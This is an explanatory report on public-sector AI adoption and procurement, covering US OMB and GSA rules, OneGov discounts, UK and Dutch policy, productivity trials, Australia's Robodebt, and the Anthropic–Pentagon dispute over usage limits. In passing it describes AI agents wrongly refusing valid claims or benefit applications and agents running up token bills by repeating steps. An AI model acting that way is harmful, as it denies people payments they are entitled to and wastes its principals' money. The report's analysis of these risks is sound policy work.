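A third survey, by the recruitment testing company SHL, is much harder to believe. About 19% of the American workers who answered said an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. That share of the whole workforce would be tens of millions of people, but employers attributed fewer than 200,000 announced job cuts to AI in 2025 and the first eleven months of 2026 combined. The respondents may have been unrepresentative, or may have understood the question loosely.

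Companies that replace staff with AI have little reason to publicise it when they hire people back. Lucy Beaumont of SHL says that shareholders may have loved the original cuts, so managers rehire quietly. Other firms then hear about the savings but not the rehiring, and may repeat the mistake. Customers may not hear about the rehiring either. If an insurer brings back its claims handlers after a bad year, people whose claims an AI agent wrongly refused will still not be paid unless someone reopens their files.

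## Why governments automate

Public agencies usually automate because they have too little money or too few staff for the work, or because political leaders tell them to. Unlike businesses, they have no rival firms to undercut them and no shareholders to satisfy. They also don't lose customers by making mistakes. A home insurer that refuses too many valid claims may lose customers to other insurers, but a person whose benefits are wrongly stopped can't claim them from another government.

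### Pressure without competitors

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 applications a week and its caseworkers can decide 950. The backlog would grow by 2,600 applications a year. If the legislature won't pay for more caseworkers, automating the simplest applications may be the only way to stop the backlog growing. Applicants may have no other income while they wait, so the argument for automation can be stronger here than in an insurer's claims department.

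But the office can count its backlog every week, while wrongful refusals come to light slowly, as they do at the insurer. A manager under pressure to shorten the queue could therefore accept more errors than she realises.

Staff cuts add to this pressure. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of US federal agencies, launched a discount purchasing programme called OneGov in April 2025, while the Trump administration was cutting spending and the workforce (FedScoop, *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*). GSA's then acting head, Stephen Ehikian, said that automation was "not about eliminating workers" (FedScoop, *GSA acting head says nearly half of agency workforce is using GSAi*). But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) suggests that agencies may have become more hesitant to adopt AI because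 the administration linked it to job cuts.

Political leaders also set goals. In September 2026, President Trump ordered the creation of America.gov, where people will be able to ask questions in plain language and complete some government transactions. The order concerns services with more than 100,000 users a year, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*. Anil Chaudhry, the Transportation Department's senior AI adviser, told federal employees that the worst thing they could do was "not be innovative", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*.

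Rivalry between states is another motive. GSA (2025) said its first deal for Anthropic's Claude would "help cement U.S. leadership in AI innovation". A presidential directive in June 2026 told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

An intelligence agency has good reason to hurry if a hostile state might get better cyber tools first. The argument for hurrying is much weaker for a benefits office, because processing applications sooner gives it no advantage over China. Edwards (2025) objects in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* that nobody has defined the finish line of this race, or even settled whether the competitors are countries or American companies.

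### What the White House requires of agencies

The main federal instructions come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) tells agencies to remove unnecessary requirements and adopt AI faster. It was still current in September 2026, when the General Services Administration cited it in announcing a new deal with OpenAI. A second OMB memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), adds contract terms for language models.

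M-25-21 sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. Before deploying such a system, the agency must test it, assess its impact and have someone who didn't help develop the system review the assessment. After that, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected must have access to a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal. If a system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must safely stop using it.

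These protections are sensible, but agencies can get around them. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies must still apply the safeguards where practicable. The officer can also waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Because the officer's job includes promoting AI within the agency, they may want the project receiving the waiver to succeed. But OMB requires agencies to report waivers to it within 30 days and publish a summary of each, which should discourage casual use.

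The words "principal basis" also leave room for interpretation. In August 2026, the federal government's personnel office, OPM, told agencies that using AI to help evaluate job applicants probably wouldn't count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That is reasonable if a recruiter reads every application, but if the recruiter reads only the fifty the system ranks highest, the system has in effect rejected the rest.

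M-25-21 doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow its rules on high-impact AI. Other policies cover these uses, but the general federal safeguards are missing where rivalry between countries creates the strongest pressure to move quickly.

### What the federal inventory shows

Most US federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings puts the increase at 69% because it starts from a higher count for 2024. Agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of the uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

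Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA listed 425 uses, a rise of roughly 2,260%, according to FedScoop. By those figures, NASA accounts for more than a fifth of the total increase. The inventory also counts a chatbot for thousands of employees and a small image classifier as one use each. It leaves out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and anything deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting initiative.

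An earlier count focused on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all AI uses at those agencies doubled. Language models were therefore spreading much faster than older kinds of AI.

Agencies classified 445 of the 2025 uses as high-impact. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about risk measures. Agencies had until April 2026 to document their safeguards, so some may not have finished. A missing entry doesn't prove that nobody tested the system, but the public can't tell whether the safeguards exist.

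Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the high-risk category, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of these, the agency justified the change by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The narrower definition has therefore already removed some uses from the stricter rules.

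### Dollar deals and what follows them

OneGov made AI almost free for agencies to try. The lowest price GSA announced was $0.42 per agency for Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The table shows how three other offers have changed.

| Product | Introductory price | Terms announced in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage for 27 months from 1 October |
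| Anthropic's Claude | $1 | 40% off usage |
| Google's Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Same price until 28 February 2027 |

The new ChatGPT and Claude deals charge by the token and require no minimum purchase. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) describes the Claude terms, which Anthropic agreed to while in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* reports the Gemini extension.

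By October 2026, GSA credited OneGov with more than $1.8 billion in savings, about $1.6 billion of it from AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026). A month earlier, GSA had claimed $1.4 billion in savings from AI deals that gave roughly 3.5 million employees access. That is about $400 per employee, including those who never used the software. A discount saves money only if the agency would otherwise have paid the higher price, and few agencies would have bought licences for all their staff. The savings are easier to believe for software that agencies were already buying separately, often at different prices.

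Critics worry about what agencies will pay once they depend on the products. In *The coming AI reckoning*, Garland (2026), a procurement lawyer, compares the dollar deals with a contract under which the Department of Veterans Affairs pays Microsoft $930 million a year. He argues that Microsoft rarely faces real competition for government work because its products are so hard to replace. The AI discounts generally covered chat products but not the APIs that agencies would need to build systems that work with several suppliers. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief, filed formal protests saying the deals were designed to lock agencies in. GAO dismissed the protests because it had no jurisdiction, so it never ruled on that argument.

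An agency can usually take its documents with it when it changes supplier, but it may have to rebuild its search indexes and agents, and a model fine-tuned on one company's platform won't run on another's. Suppose a benefits office pays $1 million a year for AI after the discount. A rival offers equally good results for $800,000, but moving would cost $500,000 (all invented figures). The office would need two and a half years to recover that cost, longer than OpenAI's 27-month deal lasts, so it might reasonably stay with the more expensive supplier.

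OPM tried to avoid this by buying six competing products for $1 each. More than 70% of its employees actively use at least one, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Gives Every Employee Access to 6 AI Tools Through OneGov*. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wants staff to move to whichever product is best, so that suppliers must keep competing. This approach should work well for drafting and research, where an employee can switch by opening another window, but it would help less with an agent connected to a benefits database.

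The trials also let agencies learn cheaply what AI was useful for, and some used the OneGov prices to negotiate their own contracts. But Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's office of IT products, has said prices will "eventually increase". GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects federal AI use to slow over the next eight to ten months as discounts expire, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. If he is right, most agencies are not yet locked in, since an agency that depended on AI would have to keep paying.

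Charging by the token also gives suppliers an interest in heavy use. FedScoop's *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results*, an opinion article by a former Pentagon official, points out that longer answers and agents that repeat steps raise the bill whether or not they help anyone. An agency could pay for results instead, but it would have to know what result it wants and how to measure it.

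### Britain's savings estimates

British ministers have promised much larger gains. The government's *State of Digital Government Review* (2025) estimated that fully digitising the public sector could bring savings and productivity benefits worth more than £45 billion a year. The estimate covers digital technology in general, including moving services online and reducing fraud, although ministers often cite it when they talk about AI. Most of the £45 billion comes from simplifying and automating work. As in a company, the gain depends on what departments do with the hours saved.

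*AI for Bureaucratic Productivity* (2024), a paper from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, estimates that UK central government handles about a billion transactions with the public each year. Around 143 million of these are complex but repetitive, and the paper rates 84% of that group as highly automatable. Saving one minute on each complex transaction would free about 1,200 person-years of work a year.

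The one minute saved per case is an assumption, and a modest one, because 1,200 person-years is roughly a quarter of 1% of the work of a civil service with about half a million staff. For savings to reach tens of billions of pounds, AI would have to save far more time per case, or save time across hospitals, schools and councils as well.

The government used a similar method for Consult, an AI tool that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. In a Scottish test with more than 2,000 responses, its results closely matched those of human analysts. The government then multiplied the expected saving per consultation by about 500 consultations a year to estimate an annual saving of 75,000 days of work, worth £20 million. The test is reasonable evidence that the tool can sort responses, but the annual saving also depends on how many consultations resemble the Scottish one and how much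 checking officials do.

Auditors and Parliament have focused on whether departments can achieve such gains. The National Audit Office found in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024) that 37% of the 87 public bodies it surveyed had deployed AI, usually for only one or two purposes. A year later, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee warned that old technology and poor data were putting AI adoption at risk. AI can't save caseworkers much time if they still have to copy its answers into an outdated database. About 28% of central government's systems were outdated in 2024, and 21 of the 72 highest-risk systems had no funding for repairs.

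### The Dutch approach

The Netherlands started with much tighter restrictions. In December 2023, its government told central departments not to use generative AI tools they had no contract for, such as the public version of ChatGPT, where doing so risked breaking privacy or copyright law. Departments had to assess the risks before using such tools. The government relaxed its position in 2025 but kept conditions on use.

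The Dutch government also gave €13.5 million to GPT-NL, a project by Dutch public research organisations to build a language model. A public model could reduce dependence on American suppliers, though that budget is tiny compared with what the leading developers spend. Dutch officials had a particular reason for caution, because their tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. But caution also means that staff wait longer for useful tools, and some will probably use them privately anyway.

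### What public-sector trials measured

Trials with civil servants have produced very different results, partly because they measured different things.

| Trial | Sample | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, Microsoft 365 Copilot, late 2024 | 20,000 civil servants | Staff estimated their own savings | 26 minutes saved a day |
| UK Department for Business and Trade, same product, late 2024 | 1,000 licences | Surveys, interviews and observed tasks | No robust evidence of higher productivity |
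| State of Pennsylvania, ChatGPT, 2024 | 175 employees | Staff estimated their own savings | 95 minutes saved on days they used it |

The 26 minutes would add up to nearly two weeks a year per person. But people are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken, and they can forget the time they spent checking the answer. Pennsylvania's employees may have saved more because there were fewer of them and they had more suitable work, or they may have been more enthusiastic.

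A closer evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade, published in 2025, found that staff wrote emails and summarised reports faster and better with Copilot. In the observed tasks, they made slides faster but worse, and analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately, than colleagues without it. The department could not show that the time saved made anyone more productive overall. The observed groups were small, so the spreadsheet result is only a warning, but it is a good reason not to estimate savings by multiplying 26 minutes by the size of the civil service.

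All three trials tested assistants rather than agents that decide cases. GSA says it saved more than 300,000 hours in the first half of 2025, but this is weak evidence about such agents. The savings came largely from robotic process automation, which follows fixed rules, and GSA measured them itself.

Agencies may also fail to learn from one another. GAO examined 44 AI contracts and agreements and found that officials were not systematically collecting lessons from them, according to FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says*. An agency can therefore start buying a product that another agency has found saves no time.

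### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government counts on savings before it knows whether a system works. The scheme compared two sets of records and did simple arithmetic, without using general-purpose AI.

Australian welfare payments depended on the income that recipients reported every fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. When the two didn't match, welfare staff used to investigate, for instance by asking an employer for payslips, which limited them to about 20,000 cases a year. In its 2015 budget, the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years by strengthening checks on welfare payments, and much of that saving depended on automating the work.

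The new system divided a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported, she had to prove that she didn't owe money, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If she couldn't, or didn't reply, the system used the average to calculate a debt. At its peak, it started about 20,000 cases a week.

The method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. The system would calculate that she had failed to report A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had correctly reported earning nothing.

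Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way didn't fit the law, but the plan that reached ministers said no change in the law was necessary. From 2017, some tribunal members ruled against debts based on averaging. The government didn't appeal, and those rulings weren't published, so each helped only the person who brought the case. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

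By then, it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It repaid the money and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, then a further A$475 million in 2025. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

In its 2023 report, the Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had misled the cabinet about the scheme's legal basis, and that ministers and departments had continued the scheme despite clear warnings. According to the report's figures, Robodebt cost the government about A$565 million more than it brought in.

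Robodebt made the same error every time, so one court case could expose it. A language model might misread one person's payslip and read the next person's correctly, which would make a general fault harder to prove. But a model could also do some of the checking that Robodebt removed, such as reading payslips and detecting that a job ended in June.

The incentives apply more directly to general-purpose AI. The government had already included the savings in its budget, so anyone who questioned the method also put those savings at risk. People who were wrongly told they owed money couldn't switch to another welfare agency, and many paid because they couldn't find old payslips or assumed the government was right. A benefits office could repeat this by letting an AI agent refuse applications and leaving applicants to find the mistakes.

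OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI would not have applied to a system like Robodebt, because M-25-21 excludes software that follows only human-written rules, however many people it affects.

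## How procurement terms decide which safeguards apply

Procurement is the process by which an organisation specifies, buys, accepts and manages goods and services. A public agency has the most influence over an AI system before it signs the contract. If it forgets to ask for a safeguard at the start, it may have to pay extra later or do without. Suppose the benefits office with 1,000 applications a week wants an AI agent to handle the simplest ones. Unless the contract requires the supplier to warn the office before changing the model, the agent that handles applications in June may behave differently from the one the office tested in March.

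### Six stages of a purchase

| Stage | Safety question | What the benefits office might decide |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What may the agent do, and what must a person decide? | It may approve applications but must pass every proposed refusal to a caseworker |
| Comparison of bids | How much is a safer product worth? | Quality earns 60% of the marks and price 40% |
| Contract terms | What must the supplier disclose, and whose rules prevail in a conflict? | The supplier must report known faults, and the office's rules come first |
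| Acceptance tests | Is the agent good enough to start work? | It may wrongly propose to refuse at most 1% of valid applications |
| Monitoring | Is it still good enough after the model or the applicants change? | Staff repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model |
| Exit | Can the office stop using it without stopping payments? | The supplier hands over all records, and some caseworkers stay |

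The specification comes first because the office can't fairly reject a bid for lacking an audit log it never asked for. The specification also determines what the later tests must measure. An agent that only approves applications needs testing mainly for overpayments and fraud, while one that proposes refusals also needs testing for whether it wrongly refuses people who qualify.

When the office compares bids, the marking scheme can decide how safe a product it gets. Suppose one bidder charges $800,000 a year and scores 70 out of 100 for quality, which includes accuracy. A second charges $1 million and scores 90. The cheaper bid gets full marks for price and the other gets 80% of them. (All these figures are invented.)

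| Weight on price | First bidder | Second bidder |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | **88** | 84 |
| 40% | 82 | **86** |

The office would buy the less accurate agent if price counted for 60%, and the more accurate one if it counted for 40%. Whoever chooses the weights has to do so before the bids arrive, and may not realise that they are deciding how many applicants the agent will wrongly refuse.

The quality scores also need to be based on enough test cases. If two bidders' agents each handle 100 test applications and one makes four errors while the other makes six, the office has learned very little about which is more accurate. Two agents with the same underlying error rate of 5% would differ by at least two errors in more than half of such tests.

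A small acceptance test can miss a high error rate. An agent that wrongly refused 6% of valid applications would still have about a 5% chance of handling 50 of them without a mistake (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, the office would need to test about 300 valid applications and find no mistakes. If it receives 600 valid applications a week, a 6% error rate would mean 30 more wrongful refusals each week than a 1% rate. The test cases also have to resemble real ones. Robodebt's income-averaging method would have passed a test in which everyone earned the same amount each fortnight.

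Once the agent starts work, the office needs to know what it does and when it changes. GSA, the US federal purchasing agency, covers both in a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, an agent must provide a summary of the steps it records, but does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning. A caseworker could therefore find out that the agent had opened the wrong payslip, but if it had misread the right one, the summary would not explain why.

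The supplier must also give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). If the developer retires the model, the supplier only has to tell the agency within five business days of hearing about it. The time the agency has for new tests then depends on how early the developer announced the retirement.

When a contract ends, GSA's clause requires the supplier to let the agency export its data in open or standard formats, and then to delete what remains, including any model fine-tuned for the agency. An office that might later need to reopen wrongful refusals should therefore export the AI agent's records before the supplier deletes them. An office that has dismissed its caseworkers also can't easily switch off a faulty agent, even if the contract permits it.

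### What a large buyer can demand

Suppliers accept costly terms more readily from large customers. An interface that lets customers run their own tests might cost a supplier $500,000 to build, which is 1% of a $50 million contract but five times the value of a $100,000 one. A supplier that builds the interface for one large customer may then offer it to smaller ones too.

The US government has used its position as a buyer to ask for information. In December 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, told agencies to obtain enough documentation to assess how suppliers of language models manage risks, but advised against demanding sensitive details such as model weights. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that 43 agencies had by then signed up for the General Services Administration's cheap AI deals. A supplier that refused the government's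 terms would risk losing many customers at once.

The OMB memorandum had a partly political purpose. It carried out a presidential order against "woke AI", under which agencies should buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. An agency can use the same documents and tests to check whether a model invents facts or whether its answers suit the administration.

A large buyer can also use its bargaining power to remove a supplier's safeguards. A usage policy that forbids a task protects the people the task might harm, but an official who wants the task done sees the policy as a defect in the product. The first draft of GSA's clause contained both kinds of demand.

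### GSA's first draft

GSA circulated the draft on 6 March 2026 as part of an update to its main purchasing schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. Suppliers initially had two weeks to comment. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, called the draft "a huge policy in an emerging area of the law", according to FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*.

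GSA's draft clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's or developer's "discretionary policies", and it would have overridden any conflicting terms set by the supplier.

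These terms would have overridden much of a developer's usage policy. For example, if the law allowed an agency to refuse benefits without the human review that Anthropic requires, Anthropic would have had little contractual basis to object.

The draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights. A supplier would probably have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked lawful requests, but could have left in place refusals that the developer had trained into the model. It is unclear whether an agency would have accepted those refusals, because the ban on refusals did not otherwise distinguish between filters and trained refusals.

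The same draft contained useful safeguards. The government could test a system at any time with its own benchmarks and suspend it if it performed badly. Suppliers had to support human oversight and disclose known limitations. They also had to report within seven days any change that materially weakened the system's safety guardrails, though GSA reserved the right to override some of those guardrails itself.

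### What survived in the final clause

GSA published a revised draft in June. The lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that it dropped both the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals. The new licence covered only the purposes and scope of the contract, and only features that the supplier already sold commercially. Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) lists a "no refusals" requirement among the terms that remained. Pullin and colleagues are more convincing because they compare the drafts term by term and cite the paragraph that replaced the old licence.

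GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, apparently without restoring either term. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* mentions neither in its account of the changes since June, most of which reduced suppliers' obligations.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | The contract's purposes and scope | A licence to use the model, apparently without the March wording |
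| Refusals under a supplier's policy | Forbidden | Ban removed | Ban apparently still absent |
| Foreign AI | Forbidden, including components | Suppliers must favour American-controlled models | Similar, with exceptions for some open models |
| Accuracy and neutrality | Suppliers make commercial efforts to ensure both | Suppliers must ensure both | Suppliers make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
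| Government testing | At any time | At any time | Right kept |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Report of weaker safeguards | Within seven days | Within seven days, later in emergencies | Within seven days, with separate rules for emergencies |
| Conflict with supplier's terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails |

The last row matters less than it did in March, because the clause can override a usage policy only where the two conflict. Without a licence for any lawful purpose, a policy rule that a person must review benefit decisions probably doesn't conflict with the clause and so stays in force. Agencies can still get broader rights in a particular contract if the supplier agrees.

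The final clause could indirectly weaken developers' monitoring for misuse, because it lets security and support providers see government data only as far as the contract requires. If a developer made longer data storage and human review a condition of access, as Anthropic did for its Fable models, the clause might override that condition. Agencies have good reasons for confidentiality, but they would then have to do more of the monitoring themselves.

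Civil-liberties groups generally welcomed the final version. In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it gave officials less opportunity for "political weaponization". But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that people would disagree about what counts as ideological. A supplier worried about losing a contract might train its model to avoid whatever it expects the current administration to dislike.

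The clause applies only when GSA buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It usually leaves out a contractor's internal use of AI, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its normal purchasing rules that remains policy until GSA rescinds it or completes formal rulemaking. Suppliers and campaigners will therefore have another chance to argue over the wording.

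### Suppliers who don't control the model

Many agencies buy AI from integrators, which may be unable to meet the government's terms. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The March draft of the clause would have made the company responsible for its AI developer's compliance, even though the company used the developer's model under a standard online agreement that it couldn't negotiate.

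OMB had recognised the problem in its December memorandum, where it noted that suppliers closer to the original developer generally have more information and that a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. An integrator might know only that the model's name has changed, and so be unable to tell the benefits office whether the new model refuses more valid applications.

GSA's final clause eases the integrator's burden but still holds it responsible. The integrator must make "best efforts" to check subcontractors that handle government data and pass the relevant duties on to them. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, it can demonstrate compliance partly through subcontractors' own attestations. These are easy to collect, but they add little if the developer has never tested its model on the kind of work the agency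 does.

A large agency can reduce this weakness by contracting directly with the developer or by running its own tests. Testing is often the better option for a benefits office because it covers the whole agent, including the integrator's instructions and the connection to the office's records. However, the office can't learn from these tests what the developer plans to change.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

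The Pentagon was negotiating over lawful use at the same time, with much higher stakes. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic was also the first developer of the most advanced models to offer them on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). In August 2025, GSA added Claude to its purchasing schedule, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*, so civilian agencies could buy it too.

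Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but would not let the government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making the decision.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to the appeals court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

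The next day, President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. The ban covered civilian agencies as well as the military, and Anthropic lost its OneGov deal with GSA. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The same day, GSA circulated its own draft with the "any lawful" wording.

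A supply-chain-risk designation has much wider effects than cancelling a contract. If the Pentagon had only cancelled its contract with Anthropic, a defence company could still have used Claude to write software for a Pentagon project. Under the designation, the company had to certify that it did not use Claude for such work. Thubron notes in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive the label, which is more commonly applied to foreign adversaries.

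Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily stopped the administration from enforcing the broader ban. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, then refused to suspend the Pentagon's other designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they thought the harm was mostly financial and gave more weight to military purchasing during an active conflict.

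On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic and set aside the designation before her. She found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticising it, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. She saw no basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage its own model. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

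### How two courts could disagree

The two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Which conduct counts | Sabotage or subversion | Sabotage, malicious additions, extracting data or otherwise manipulating the product |
| Who decided | Judge Lin | The D.C. Circuit |
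| Do Anthropic's restrictions qualify? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Lin had to decide whether a company that openly enforced its contract was an adversary engaged in sabotage or subversion, and concluded that it wasn't. The D.C. Circuit mainly had to interpret the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude's design when it trained the model not to do certain tasks. Under this reading, the company's reasons didn't matter. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

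Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as the kind of risk that justifies a blacklist. Her reading is more consistent with the definition's references to sabotage and malicious additions, because a supplier does these things secretly or against the customer's interests. The majority's reading fits the words "any person" better. It also addresses a real problem for the Pentagon, since a system that refuses a task in the middle of an operation is unreliable whatever the developer's motives.

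The majority's reading could also cover any major developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests and officials might fear that those refusals would interfere with military work. The Pentagon must still find a significant risk and show that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But if judges largely defer to it on both points, officials' own restraint will be the main limit on this power.

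GSA's March draft concentrated on suppliers' policies and would have let them leave trained refusals in place. In an odd contrast, trained refusals brought Anthropic under the law in the Pentagon's case.

The two rulings are compatible. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The D.C. Circuit's decision doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude, and GSA again offers it to them through OneGov. Contractors can also use it for work unconnected with the Pentagon. Anthropic said after the September ruling that it was considering further review.

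### Who should decide which lawful uses a model allows

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a use of AI or refuse to fund it, but neither can replace the head of a private company. If a few developers supply the most capable models and each sets its own limits, their executives could decide what the armed forces are able to do. Developers might also change those limits once the military depends on their models, and a commander planning an operation needs to know that the software will work as agreed in the contract.

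Anthropic's best argument is that a company may refuse to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. A developer knows more than most customers about how its model fails. A model that occasionally misreads a document may be acceptable in an office but not in a weapon that fires without human approval. Refusing also leaves the government free to buy another product, build its own or ask Congress for new powers.

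A contract term that allows only "lawful" uses restricts a government less than it seems to. The government's own lawyers usually judge first whether a use is lawful, and on secret programmes few outsiders can challenge them. The law can also lag behind the technology. For example, American agencies can often lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers. When analysts had to read the data themselves, the cost limited how many people they could follow. AI can remove that limit without any change in the law.

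The argument that the government can buy elsewhere holds only if other suppliers will accept the use, and OpenAI sets similar limits on surveillance and the use of force. If all the leading developers refused the same lawful use, the government would have no comparable alternative. Their terms would together restrict it somewhat as a law would, but without anyone having voted for them.

Both arguments support having the developer state its limits before the sale and letting the government decide whether to buy. Anthropic disclosed its two limits, so the Pentagon had good grounds to choose another supplier. It also had a reasonable case for keeping Claude out of contractors' weapons software, where an unexpected refusal could endanger soldiers. The case for stopping a contractor from using Claude to edit a progress report is weaker. Punishing a company for limits it disclosed also gives other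 developers a reason to keep quiet about theirs, which would leave military buyers knowing less about what their systems will refuse.

### European model clauses

Public buyers in Europe can attach voluntary model clauses for AI to their normal contracts. A network of public purchasing officials supported by the European Commission published the clauses in 2023 and updated them in 2025. One version covers high-risk AI, such as a system that helps decide who gets public benefits, and a lighter version covers other uses.

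The high-risk version writes requirements from the EU's AI Act into the contract, so the buyer can enforce them itself even if no regulator investigates. The supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The clauses also cover help with explaining individual decisions, which would matter to someone whose application the agent had refused.

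GSA's March draft and the European clauses both include terms on documentation and human oversight, but the European clauses have no equivalent to the draft's right to every lawful use. They are meant to protect the people affected by a system as well as the agency that buys it, so a supplier's limits on dangerous uses mostly serve the same purpose.

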